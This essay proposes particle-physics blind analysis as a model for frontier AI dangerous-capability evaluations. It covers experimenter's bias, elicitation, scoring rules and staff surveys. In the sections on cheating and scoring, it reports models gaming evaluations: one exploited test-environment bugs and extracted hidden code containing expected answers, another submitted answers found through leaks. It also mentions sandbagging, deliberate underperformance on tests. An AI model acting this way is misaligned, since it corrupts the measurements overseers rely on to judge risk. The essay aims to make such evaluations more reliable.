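# Blind analysis in particle physics as a model for evaluating frontier AI models

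## Why physicists hide results from themselves, and what an AI threshold evaluation is

In a blind analysis, researchers settle every choice about the analysis before they can see the result. The method is common in particle physics. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines it as a measurement performed "without looking at the answer". It aims to prevent experimenter's bias, in which knowing a result influences the choices that produce it. This can happen without dishonesty, since a physicist who has seen the number may check it less carefully when it looks right. Once the analysis is fixed, the physicists reveal the result, a step they call unblinding or "opening the box".

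In a blind analysis, physicists don't see the final answer until the last step, and they commit beforehand to publishing it whatever it turns out to be. Oser (2010), in *Blind Analyses*, a talk at the University of British Columbia, stressed that they do look at the data, that they may correct mistakes, and that a blind result can still be wrong. In medicine's double-blind trials, neither patient nor doctor knows who is getting the drug, because a patient's expectations can change how the patient fares. Particles have no expectations, so physicists blind only themselves, as Junk and Lyons (2020) point out in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*.

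Blind analysis has spread beyond physics. In a 2015 essay in Nature, the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the cosmologist Saul Perlmutter called for its wider use (Stanford News, 2015). People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have a comparable problem, since they too make many choices between a model's first attempt at a task and the verdict on the model. Using blind analysis in these tests is still mostly a proposal.

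### Dunnington's hidden angle

In 1932 Frank Dunnington published a measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, for which earlier experimenters had found widely differing values. In his apparatus, the ratio was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector. The design called for an angle of about 340 degrees. Dunnington asked his machinist to make the angle close to that, but not exact, and to keep the true figure from him.

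He then took data, looked for sources of error and made corrections, knowing that his result was off by an unknown amount. An angle one degree away from 340 would have shifted the ratio by about 0.3 per cent, so he could not tell whether a correction moved the result towards the value he expected or away from it. He measured the angle accurately only when he was ready to publish, and then used it to calculate the final result.

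His paper explains that he did this because it is "easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value". An experimenter cannot change the natural phenomenon, but can look for corrections that shift the result toward that value.

The case is simple because nothing else in the experiment depended on the angle. Klein and Roodman note in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* that Dunnington could complete every correction without knowing it, so hiding it made his work almost no harder. Few modern experiments have a single quantity that can be hidden this easily.

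### How a known result distorts a measurement

A particle detector records events, which are collisions or decays together with the tracks and energies of the particles produced. Most events have nothing to do with the effect under study, so physicists apply cuts, which are rules for keeping some events and discarding the rest, such as a minimum energy or a limit on how badly a track may fit. The remaining events are a mixture of signal, if there is any, and background, which consists of ordinary events that look like signal. Klein and Roodman describe how knowing the result can bias the way physicists tune cuts, judge single events, and decide when to stop.

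Physicists can tune a cut to favor a result because its exact value is partly arbitrary. A limit of 0.88 might give just as sensitive a measurement as a limit of 0.92. But the two limits select different events, so the results will differ a little, and someone who can see both results can choose the limit that gives the more attractive result.

It takes very little of this to produce a false signal. Suppose, following a worked example of Klein and Roodman, that an analysis starts with 2,500 events in the region where a new particle might show up, all of them background, and applies ten cuts that should each keep 90 per cent. About 872 events ought to remain, with a normal random scatter of about 30, the square root of 872. Now let each cut keep one per cent more than it should, 90.9 per cent in place of 90. Over ten cuts the excess compounds to 1.01¹⁰, or about 10.5 per cent, which is 91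 extra events and three times the normal scatter. In symbols, for m equal cuts with true acceptance A and biased acceptance A′, applied to N events, the apparent significance is

S = [(A′/A)ᵐ − 1] × √(N·Aᵐ).

Here S is about 3, or "three sigma", the conventional threshold in particle physics for calling a result evidence of something new.

Klein and Roodman concede that a bias of one per cent on every cut is hard to reach by accident. It requires either data that have already fluctuated upwards or deliberate effort. A simulation by Oser better shows the effect of an ordinary, well-meant procedure. An imaginary graduate student tunes ten cuts on the data, moving each only between 0.88 and 0.92, a range within which the student's own simulations cannot determine the best value. For each cut, the student picks the value that makes the signal largest, so as not to miss a discovery. On 1,000 artificial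 data sets containing no signal, this procedure raised the average significance from zero to 1.1 sigma and the chance of a three-sigma result from 0.2 to 4.5 per cent.

Judging individual events matters most in searches for very rare processes, where one or two events can determine the result. Physicists can then examine each event separately, and almost every event has something odd about it if they look closely enough. They can discard an unwelcome event as background because it looks odd, but keep a welcome one that is just as odd. Discarding events this way makes an experiment appear to rule out more than it has, while keeping them can produce a false discovery.

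The same thing can happen with whole batches of data. In the 1960s physicists reported with very high significance that the mass peak of the A2 meson, a short-lived particle, was split in two, and theorists tried to explain it. According to Oser, the experimenters had been throwing out runs in which the split did not appear. They could always find some fault with such a run because their detector was so complicated.

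Klein and Roodman think the most common source of the bias is probably the decision that a measurement is finished. Barlow describes the usual routine in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*. The experimenter compares the result with accepted theory or other experiments and, if it disagrees, looks for a bug in the analysis. There probably is one, so the experimenter fixes it and keeps searching until the agreement is acceptable. Each correction may be genuine, but a result that agreed from the start would never have had the same scrutiny. The routine therefore removes mistakes that push the answer away from the expected value but leaves in those that push it closer.

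Einstein seems to have made this mistake. In 1915 he and W. J. de Haas measured how much an iron cylinder twists when a magnetic field magnetises it, which gives the ratio of the iron's magnetism to its angular momentum. Theory at the time predicted a ratio of 1 in the natural units of the problem, and they found 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is 2. According to Oser, they knew that stray fields, alignment problems and saturation effects affected the experiment, but thought they had these under control once the answer came out as expected. Later experimenters removed one error after another and converged on 2.

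A badly calibrated instrument also biases a measurement, but physicists can usually estimate the size of that effect and widen their stated uncertainty to cover it. Klein and Roodman argue that nobody can do this for experimenter's bias, so the only remedy is to prevent it. They also stress that hiding the result does not fix a poor instrument or a flawed method.

### The evidence from past measurements

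The evidence that such bias has shaped published physics is circumstantial, because no one can find out afterwards what result an experimenter was half-consciously hoping for.

The best-known case is the speed of light. Four measurements between 1930 and 1940 agreed with one another but were about 17 kilometres per second too low. TIME (1950) reported a new reading of 186,282 miles per second, compared with the 186,271 that scientists had trusted for years. The error is only about six parts in 100,000, but it is several times the experimenters' stated uncertainty. They had also used different techniques, so a shared instrumental fault is a less likely explanation. R. T. Birge, who reviewed these experiments in 1957, suspected that the investigators had stopped hunting for errors once their results were close to the accepted value.

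To look for the same pattern in newer work, Klein and Roodman took four quantities with long records: the lifetime of the neutron, the lifetime of the short-lived neutral kaon, the mass of the lambda particle, and a ratio of two coupling strengths in neutron decay. They used individual measurements rather than the Particle Data Group's periodic averages, because each average includes most of the measurements behind the one before, so the averages would move together in any case. They compared each measurement with the average in print at the time and with the value accepted in 2004.

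They used chi-squared, which is calculated by dividing each measurement's distance from the reference value by its stated uncertainty, squaring the results, and adding them up. If the measurements scatter around the reference value as widely as their uncertainties imply, the total is close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of measurements. Chi-squared was 131.2 for 83 degrees of freedom when the reference values were the earlier averages, and 249.7 for about 82 when they were the final values.

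Neither fit is good. A total above 116 would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred, so the stated uncertainties were too small in both comparisons. The gap between the two totals suggests bias. The 2004 values are the better estimate of the truth, so independent measurements should lie at least as close to them as to the older averages, but these measurements lay closer to the older averages.

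Klein and Roodman say the effect is not striking and admit that they picked the four quantities themselves. They also note that results could agree with each other and miss the true value without experimenter's bias, if several teams used the same technique with the same neglected flaw or lacked a physical correction that nobody yet knew about. Junk and Lyons repeat the caution. The figures are what one would expect from experimenter's bias, but shared errors could have produced them just as well.

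Another clue is that results agree too closely. Roodman cites about fourteen measurements of a ratio of B-meson lifetimes whose chi-squared was 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom. Independent measurements should agree that closely only 1.5 per cent of the time. This is even weaker evidence, because cautious teams tend to overstate their uncertainties, and Junk and Lyons note that this alone lowers chi-squared.

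The argument for blinding holds even without proof of past damage, though. Experiments have become so large and expensive that it may be many years before anyone repeats one. During that time, a biased result can go uncorrected, mislead theorists and even prompt physicists to build another experiment. Given these risks, Klein and Roodman think blinding is generally worth the extra time and effort.

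### From free quarks to routine use

Quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, carry one third or two thirds of the electron's electric charge, and physicists believe that they never occur alone. In 1977 William Fairbank and his collaborators at Stanford announced that they might have found an exception. Physics Today's *Stanford group shows apparent evidence for quarks* (1977) reported that, after twelve years of work, they had evidence of fractional charge on two levitated niobium balls. In 1981 they published 39 measurements, 14 of which matched the fractional charge of quarks.

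To calculate the charge on a ball from the raw readings, the group had to make many decisions, such as which runs to accept and which corrections to apply. Junk and Lyons write that the group made these decisions while looking at the charge each would produce. To prevent this, the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a random number to every charge it displayed, and that the group subtract that number only after making all its decisions.

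Accounts of what happened next differ. Junk and Lyons say that the experiment published no further results. Oser says that the group tried the procedure on new data and found no fractional charges after removing the random numbers. A physics blog, Copasetic Flow's *The Strange Story of Free Fractional Charge* (2013), cites a 1988 paper by the group and reports that the blind results were published, but were inconclusive and came with a warning that the students in charge had set up the apparatus incorrectly. If the blog is right about that paper, the group did not stop publishing once it had to work blind. The stronger evidence against free quarks in niobium came from another team. *The Search for Stable, Massive, Elementary Particles* reports that this team studied about four times as much of the metal and found no fractional charge.

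Lyons (2016), in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, counts Alvarez's advice as the first use of blind analysis in particle physics. Klein and Roodman date the modern practice to around 1990 and to E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, though they acknowledge that physicists had already been discussing the idea for at least ten years. The two accounts are compatible because Alvarez proposed blinding as a check on a claim that others had already made, whereas the E791 team made it part of their own search. They were looking for a kaon decay that the accepted theory forbade, so even a single event could have mattered greatly. They did not look at the data in the region where the decay would appear until their cuts were final.

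Other experiments followed, sometimes reluctantly. Roodman recalls that the BABAR collaboration, which studied B mesons at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, had reservations at first but came to treat blind analysis as a standard method. In 2010 Oser described the practice as spreading fast but not yet universal, and claimed to have seen more acrimony over it than over almost any other topic in physics. Some objected that analysts working blind couldn't know whether they had got the right answer. Oser remarked that saying this aloud often ended the debate, because the objectors were admitting that they had been using the answer to check their work.

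The complaint about delay has more merit. Lyons agrees that a blind analysis usually takes longer. Klein and Roodman reply that, in the experiments they reviewed, the delay came from analysts checking their work more carefully before unblinding, which is a large part of the benefit. In 2020 Junk and Lyons listed blind analysis among the field's common safeguards, though they wrote that many analyses, not all, were blind.

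### What an AI threshold evaluation consists of

An AI threshold evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous ability at a level where a developer's policy or a law calls for added safeguards. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how its members run these tests. Several members have published safety frameworks that specify when they will test and what the results will lead to. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also have frameworks.

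In a framework of this kind, the developer names in advance capability thresholds, which are abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A typical one is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A threshold describes what could happen in the world, and turning it into something evaluators can measure takes a good deal of work.

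An evaluation starts with choosing which version of the model to test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the version due for release or one very close to it. Developers may also keep copies with reduced safety restrictions, because when a model declines to answer a question, it is hard to tell whether it could have answered.

An evaluation then needs tasks, which for biological weapons can be questions of specialist knowledge or practical work. On knowledge questions, Anthropic's published test results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, compare the model's answers with the performance of people at different levels of expertise. In the most realistic and expensive tests, novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help, and the evaluators measure the difference.

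Elicitation means drawing out what the model can do. Evaluators try different prompts, give the model tools, allow it more computing time to reason, or train it further on the skill in question. They are trying to approximate what a determined misuser could get out of the model, and this effort has no natural stopping point. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how much elicitation is enough depends on the resources and techniques available to realistic adversaries, and those techniques often improve within months of a model's release.

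A scoring rule then turns the model's recorded attempts into a number. Evaluators must decide how to score refusals, failures caused by a broken tool, and successes achieved by cheating. They also have to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Particle physicists have no equivalent problem, and hiding scores from the evaluators would not prevent it.

Evaluators must still compare the number with the threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum calls this one of the most challenging parts of the evaluation. They can use expert human performance as a reference point. If a novice working with the model falls well short of an expert on the key technical tasks, evaluators can take that as a sign that an important barrier remains. Where direct evidence is limited, they rely on specialists' judgement and leave a margin for error.

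Once the evaluation is done, the developer can go ahead without the added safeguards if the model is clearly below the threshold. Otherwise, the developer may strengthen safeguards, run more demanding tests, or reassess the remaining risk with safeguards in place before deciding on release.

Much of this depends on judgement, and the person judging may well be able to see the score. The Frontier Model Forum suggests, for instance, that unexpected patterns in the results, such as very uneven performance on similar tasks, might point to a fault in the test. This is sensible advice, but it can go wrong in the way Barlow describes in physics. If evaluators look for faults mainly when a score surprises them, they will miss the faults behind unsurprising scores. A developer with a product ready to launch has an obvious reason to find a low score unsurprising, while an evaluator who already believes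 the model is dangerous may find a high score unsurprising.

The Frontier Model Forum already lists blinding in the medical sense among the candidate practices for trials with human participants. Hiding the result from evaluators while they are still making choices is a different practice, and it is harder for them than it was for Dunnington, who could complete every correction without knowing the angle. Elicitation is an effort to bring out better performance, and evaluators need to see some scores to know whether it is working. But they learn less from seeing that one prompt works better than another than from seeing whether the model has crossed the threshold. The physicists' methods are useful only if evaluators can make such comparisons, and finish elicitation and scoring, without learning which side of the threshold the model falls on.

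## Finding the choices that a known result could steer

Klein and Roodman advise physicists to keep the design of a blind analysis as simple and narrow as they can. To follow this advice, evaluators would first have to work out which of their choices a visible score could influence. The risky choices are those still open when evaluators start to see scores. A choice they settle before the model's first attempt is fairly safe, although they may remember how it affected the previous model.

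### What is still open when scores arrive

| Choice | What evaluators may still be deciding |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether to test the release candidate, earlier snapshots or a copy trained not to refuse, and whose score counts |
| Prompts | The wording, the worked examples, and any hints about strategy |
| Tools | Which software, search access and agent framework (the program that lets a model act in steps) the model gets |
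| Token budget | How much text the model may produce while it reasons and acts |
| Number of attempts | How many tries the model gets at each task, and whether one success is enough |
| Refusals | Whether to count them as failures, try again or leave them out |
| Broken tasks | Whether to repair them, drop them or let the failures stand |
| Cheating | What counts as cheating, and whether a cheating run is a failure, a success or no result |
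| Grader | Whether a person, a program or another model marks the answers, and how strictly |
| Averaging | Whether to report the mean or the best run, and over which tasks |
| End of elicitation | When to stop trying to improve the result |

Some of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between one model and the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. The model scored 55.1 per cent at low reasoning effort and 65.4 at maximum, while its predecessor scored 59.8. Anthropic also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 57.5 per cent in one agent framework and 64.7 in another. More effort can also lower a score. On a different test, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7 at high effort and 59.5 at maximum. Other choices hardly matter. A prompt urging the model to start by writing its own tests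 and to use its tools more than 100 times raised its score on a set of software problems only from 80.8 to 81.4.

The number of attempts can matter more than any of these. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved almost all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, under a rule that counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on one try in ten would have a 96 per cent chance of solving a given challenge. Whether the rule is fair depends on the danger being assessed. An attacker who can see at once that a break-in has failed can try 30 times, but someone following a laboratory protocol may not learn for weeks that a step was wrong, so a single attempt is a more realistic test. Evaluators can choose the number of attempts by considering the attacker's situation, without looking at a score.

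Trials with human participants involve further choices. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run, or were running, trials of how much a model helps people. Deciding what the comparison group may use is hard when AI tools are already part of ordinary work, and a developer may update the model halfway through the trial. Published reports often omit key details of method for safety reasons, so outsiders may be unable to check how a team dealt with such problems.

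*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives a longer list for behavioural experiments in which language models are the subjects. It lists 31 choices in seven groups, from picking the model to writing up the results. Most apply unchanged to threshold evaluations, including some that are easy to overlook, such as whether the model keeps any memory between trials, what order the instructions come in, and how software extracts an answer from a long reply. Researchers can change the extraction rule after seeing which reading of the replies supports their hypothesis, or repeat only the queries that failed.

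Vaccaro argues that the low cost of trying new versions of an experiment makes the problem worse. A psychologist has to recruit and pay people for each version, which limits how many anyone tries. With a language model, another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and the published paper need not mention it. Ordinary AI benchmarks are cheap too, but their fixed questions and scoring leave researchers fewer choices. Threshold evaluations fall somewhere in between, because they use some fixed benchmarks but often with prompts and tools that the evaluators built specifically for them.

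To show how much results can vary, Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The design combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. On the anchoring index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and supported any of these findings with agreement among three models from different companies.

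Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models really anchor. Part of the spread must come from real differences between the nine models. An evaluator testing one model would have had 270 of the 2,430 versions to choose from, and the results of those 270 may well have spread less. But the simulation did not vary tools, attempts or the treatment of cheating, which could have widened the spread. It shows that defensible choices can lead to opposite conclusions, but not how wide the range would be for one model near a danger threshold.

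### How small biases add up

In Klein and Roodman's example of a false signal, 2,500 background events pass through ten cuts that should each keep 90 per cent, and an average bias of one per cent per cut produces a signal of about three sigma. When the bias is small, their formula is close to a simpler one. If each of m cuts keeps a fraction b too many events, then

S ≈ m × b × √(N·Aᵐ).

With ten cuts and a bias of 0.01, this gives 10 × 0.01 × 29.5, or 2.95, compared with 3.09 from the full formula. The biases nearly add, so ten small ones produce about the same false signal as one that is ten times as large. The false signal also grows with the square root of the number of events. If the experimenters collect four times as many events and the bias stays at one per cent, the false signal grows from three sigma to six, because the normal scatter shrinks relative to the total while the bias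 does not.

Chance alone could produce an excess of one per cent on any single cut, but it is very unlikely to do so on all ten. The first cut should keep 2,250 of the 2,500 events, with a normal scatter of 15. An excess of one per cent is about 22 events, or one and a half times the scatter. By the tenth cut, when fewer than 1,000 events are left, one per cent is slightly less than the scatter.

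Klein and Roodman then explain that bias comes from using the same data to choose the cuts and to measure the result. If physicists tune their cuts on one data set and apply them unchanged to many others, the number of events they count will average out to the true value, however they chose the cuts. But if they retune the cuts on each data set by watching the signal region, the average can be too high.

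### Twenty equally good set-ups

Making choices and measuring results on the same data also biases AI scores, although the formula doesn't apply directly because an AI score isn't a count of events that survive a chain of cuts. An example with invented numbers shows how large the bias could be.

Suppose evaluators have 20 combinations of prompt and tools, and the model's true score is 50 with each. Scores from single runs vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the evaluators run each combination once, the best result will therefore average about 55.6, above the threshold of 53, and the worst about 44.4.

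About three of the 20 results will reach the threshold, and the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. Evaluators who report the best set-up will nearly always conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, while those who report the worst will conclude that it is far below. Both groups can defend their choice because all 20 set-ups are equally good, and a reader who sees only one result cannot tell how it was selected.

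Repeating the runs removes most of the error. If the evaluators run the winning set-up again, its expected score is 50, because the luck that made it the winner does not carry over. If they run every set-up nine times and average the results, the scatter falls to one point. The best of the 20 averages is then about 51.9, and the chance that any of them reaches the threshold falls to about 3 per cent.

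Real set-ups do differ in quality, though, and elicitation would be pointless if they didn't. Suppose the true scores of the 20 set-ups also vary around 50, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the scatter between runs stays the same. After one run of each, the best result will average 57.9, but the true score of the set-up that produced it will average 54.0, so half of its apparent advantage is luck. Even so, the model can usually reach the threshold with this set-up, and evaluators who reported only the average of 50 over all 20 set-ups would miss that.

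Evaluators should look for the best set-up, since a determined misuser would look for it too. But they should not report the score that led them to pick it, because that score may be high partly by chance. A fresh run gives a fairer figure, and fresh tasks are better still, because a prompt can suit the particular tasks on which evaluators developed it.

Anthropic deliberately leans towards high scores in its tests of dangerous abilities. For Opus 4.6, its evaluators studied failed attempts, rewrote the prompts to prevent similar failures, and used copies of the model without safety training where refusals interfered. They also tested snapshots from different stages of training, some of which were better at biology and others at hacking, and took the highest score. On one virology task they reported a "max of 5" score of 0.79, apparently the best of five attempts, against a threshold of 0.80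 for requiring a higher level of safeguards. On average, the best of five normally distributed results is about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. By contrast, most general benchmark results in the same document are averages over five trials.

Anthropic calls the use of the highest scores conservative, which is fair in that luck in picking the highest score can only make the model look more dangerous. But the practice occasionally causes a false alarm, and the published figure mixes ability with luck in unknown proportions.

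Sometimes the gain from elicitation is too large to be luck. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the model's system card, quotes Anthropic's results on a task of speeding up code that runs on AI chips. With an experimental agent framework, the model made the code 427 times faster, more than double the speedup it achieved with the standard framework. Anthropic had set a threshold of 300 times, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. If the evaluators had stopped at the standard framework, they would have recorded a score on the safe side of that threshold.

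### When the treatment of cheating decides the number

More runs reduce the effect of luck but not the effect of a scoring rule. The clearest documented case of a scoring rule's effect is from June 2026, when METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need to complete a software task that the model succeeds at half the time.

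Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same agent framework. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model.

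A run in which the model steals the answer could count as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. It could also be left out, because the model has not shown that it can't. Or it could count as a success, because finding the exploit may have taken considerable skill. But the highest of the three estimates is more than twenty times the lowest, so an evaluator who saw all of them before choosing a rule would in effect be choosing the result.

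Nothing in the document suggests that METR did this. It applied its usual rule, published the alternatives and described none of the figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below even the lower threshold, High. There is no evidence that the scoring rule affected the verdict, although it changed the figure enormously.

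METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The choices in the table are therefore not independent, because an evaluator who rewrites an instruction to improve performance may also change how much the rule on cheating affects the result.

Cheating is usually a smaller problem. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's records of past evaluations for cheating. On two widely used benchmarks, models succeeded by cheating in well under one per cent of runs. On an internal test of exploiting known software flaws, the share was 4.8 per cent, mostly because models crashed the target server without using the intended flaw. These figures are lower bounds because the search could have missed cases.

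One developer can also treat cheating in two ways within the same document. After publishing Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, Anthropic improved its detection of cheating. The new check found three more improper solutions by the model working alone, and Anthropic marked them as wrong. It found eleven by a version with several copies of the model working together, but Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked answers blocked, and the model still solved eight. Both scores fell by 0.24 points. The second would have fallen by about 0.9 if Anthropic had marked all eleven as wrong. Anthropic disclosed both corrections, and rerunning is arguably the better method, but the case shows how natural it can seem to choose a remedy after the scores are known.

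Broken tasks raise the same question on a smaller scale. A reply in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* says that METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 137 minutes and could have been 161 without spurious failures. Evaluators who expected a stronger model would have more reason to look for such failures than evaluators who thought 137 was about right.

### Second looks at unwelcome answers

Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 is an example of the uneven checking that Barlow describes in physics. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The model had reached the cutoffs on most of the tests meant to rule this out, so the decision depended mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

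Eleven of the 16 thought it unlikely that the model could replace such a researcher, even with three more months of improvements to its tools. Three thought it likely with those improvements, and two thought it possible already. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their views. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic said the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

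METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey. Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, and METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It rated this a minor issue. METR received only summaries of the conversations, and it saw no reason in them to expect that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It also learned that one of the five had never directly said the threshold was unmet, so the accurate count was fifteen employees who put the chance below 50 per cent and one who had not answered the question.

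The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings, but the other eleven could have misunderstood the question too, and nobody asked them. If one of them had a harder threshold in mind than the real one, that person's reassuring answer would have gone uncorrected. Anthropic could have avoided this by questioning all 16 again, or by asking someone who could not see the key answers to pick out the inconsistent forms.

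METR had stronger objections to the questionnaire itself. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers both someone who sees no chance and someone who sees a 49 per cent chance. METR recommended adding an option for less than one per cent. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and the heading above the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR eventually agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but relied largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests and the model's months in public use.

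Evaluators can also move the threshold. In one of Anthropic's trials, experts with PhD-level training used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had registered an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of rising ability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and consultation with experts, saying this better reflects the obstacles people meet in turning a protocol into laboratory work.

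The experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model was on the safe side of both the old and new thresholds. But with two earlier models the average had fallen from 8.4 to 5.6, close to the old threshold, and the change made the threshold harder to reach. The groups also had between two and four days, which may account for some of the differences. Anthropic gives no date for the change, so readers cannot tell whether it came before or after the new result.

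### Which way the bias runs

In particle physics, knowing the result can bias it in either direction, because the same freedom to keep or discard odd events can produce a false discovery or a limit that is too strict. Evaluators could correct for this bias with a margin if it always pushed a model's score the same way, but the physics example suggests it may not.

Several parties who hope for different results may handle the same score in an AI evaluation. A developer that hopes for a low score on a test of dangerous abilities also wants high scores to show customers, sometimes on nearly the same test. Anthropic lists SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, among the tests of Opus 4.6's general abilities. It also used 45 of the harder problems to test for dangerous autonomy. Mowshowitz notes that the model solved an average of 21.24 of them, just under the threshold of half.

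A critic may be biased in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz was suspicious because the model's scores had risen on harmless biology tests but not on the dangerous ones, and he wondered whether the follow-up to the staff survey had in effect reminded people not to say yes. Both doubts are reasonable, but a critic who questions only low scores will miss any faults that made scores too high.

An outside evaluator may hope to find something the developer missed, but it may also want the developer to invite it back. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish its findings on Sol. METR reports that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

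Different stages of one evaluation can also bias the score in opposite directions. The people doing elicitation succeed when the score rises. Those who then check for cheating and faulty grading mostly lower it, although repairing broken tasks can raise it. These biases may partly cancel out, but evaluators can't assume that they do. A safety margin that allows for weak elicitation does not protect against a false alarm.

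The decision to stop eliciting may be the easiest to influence, because elicitation has no natural end. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the latest score is 47. An evaluator who hopes the model is safe can reasonably decide that they have tried enough prompts, while one who suspects it is dangerous can just as reasonably try another. If the score were 51, the hopeful evaluator might start checking the tasks for faults, and the suspicious one might stop.

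## Hiding part of the data: signal boxes and held-out tasks

A score can't influence choices that evaluators make before they see it. Particle physicists often apply this principle by setting part of their data aside and finishing the analysis on the rest. Sometimes they hide the region where the effect would appear, which they call a hidden signal box. Other times they hide most of the data and develop the analysis on a small random sample, which they call prescaling. AI evaluators do something similar to prescaling when they keep some tasks back for a final run, as official guidance already recommends.

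### The hidden signal box

E791, the Brookhaven search for a forbidden kaon decay, was the first experiment to use a hidden box. Its team was looking for neutral kaons that decayed into only a muon and an electron. In such a decay, the combined mass of the muon and the electron, calculated from their energies and momenta, should equal the mass of the kaon. Their combined momentum should also point along the kaon beam, so its sideways part, the transverse momentum, should be close to zero. On a plot of combined mass against transverse momentum, genuine decays would fall in a small box, and the team hid all the events inside it.

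Most of the background near the box came from an ordinary decay that produces a pion, an electron and a neutrino. If the pion then turns into a muon in flight, the detector records a muon and an electron, as it would for the forbidden decay. But neutrinos carry off some of the energy, so the combined mass is usually too low. The team tuned its cuts on a sideband outside the box, made up of events with a squared transverse momentum above 144 (MeV/c)². It opened the box only when the cuts were final, found no events, and published an upper limit on how often the forbidden decay can happen. If the team had been able to see inside the box while tuning, it might have cut an event close to the edge and missed a discovery.

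Klein and Roodman set two conditions for using this method. Physicists must know where the signal would appear, which they can work out by simulation when they search for a rare decay of a known particle. They must also be able to estimate the background inside the box without using the events in it, ideally by extrapolating from a well-understood background just outside. They make this estimate before they open the box, so they have a prediction to compare with the contents.

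The box should start somewhat larger than the expected signal region. Physicists can shrink it during the analysis, for instance to improve the ratio of signal to background. They can't enlarge it, because they have already looked at the events just outside and may have tuned their cuts on them.

Hidden boxes don't suit every experiment. Physicists cannot hide signal events that they have to study to check how well their detector and cuts pick them up. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* gives the related example of LUX, an underground search for dark matter. The LUX scientists needed to look at all their data to find the few stray particles that got through the shielding, so they mixed in fake events instead of hiding a region.

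### The Higgs search of 2012

By early 2012, physicists had spent decades looking for the Higgs boson, the last undetected particle predicted by the accepted theory. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, had both found an excess of events in their 2011 data at a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Each excess had a significance of about three sigma. In the CMS search for Higgs bosons decaying into two photons, the significance fell below two sigma after the physicists allowed for chance bumps at other masses. So the teams began analyzing the 2012 data hoping for a specific result.

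*Observation and Measurement of a Standard Model Higgs Boson-like Diphoton Resonance* (Yang, 2015) describes how the CMS two-photon group dealt with this. The group reworked its analysis for the new data without looking at any events with a two-photon mass between 110 and 150 GeV. This was the whole range of the search and far wider than the signal, since the detector blurs the mass by only about 1 GeV for the best-measured photons. The background falls smoothly as the mass rises, so the group could estimate the background inside the gap from the many events on either side.

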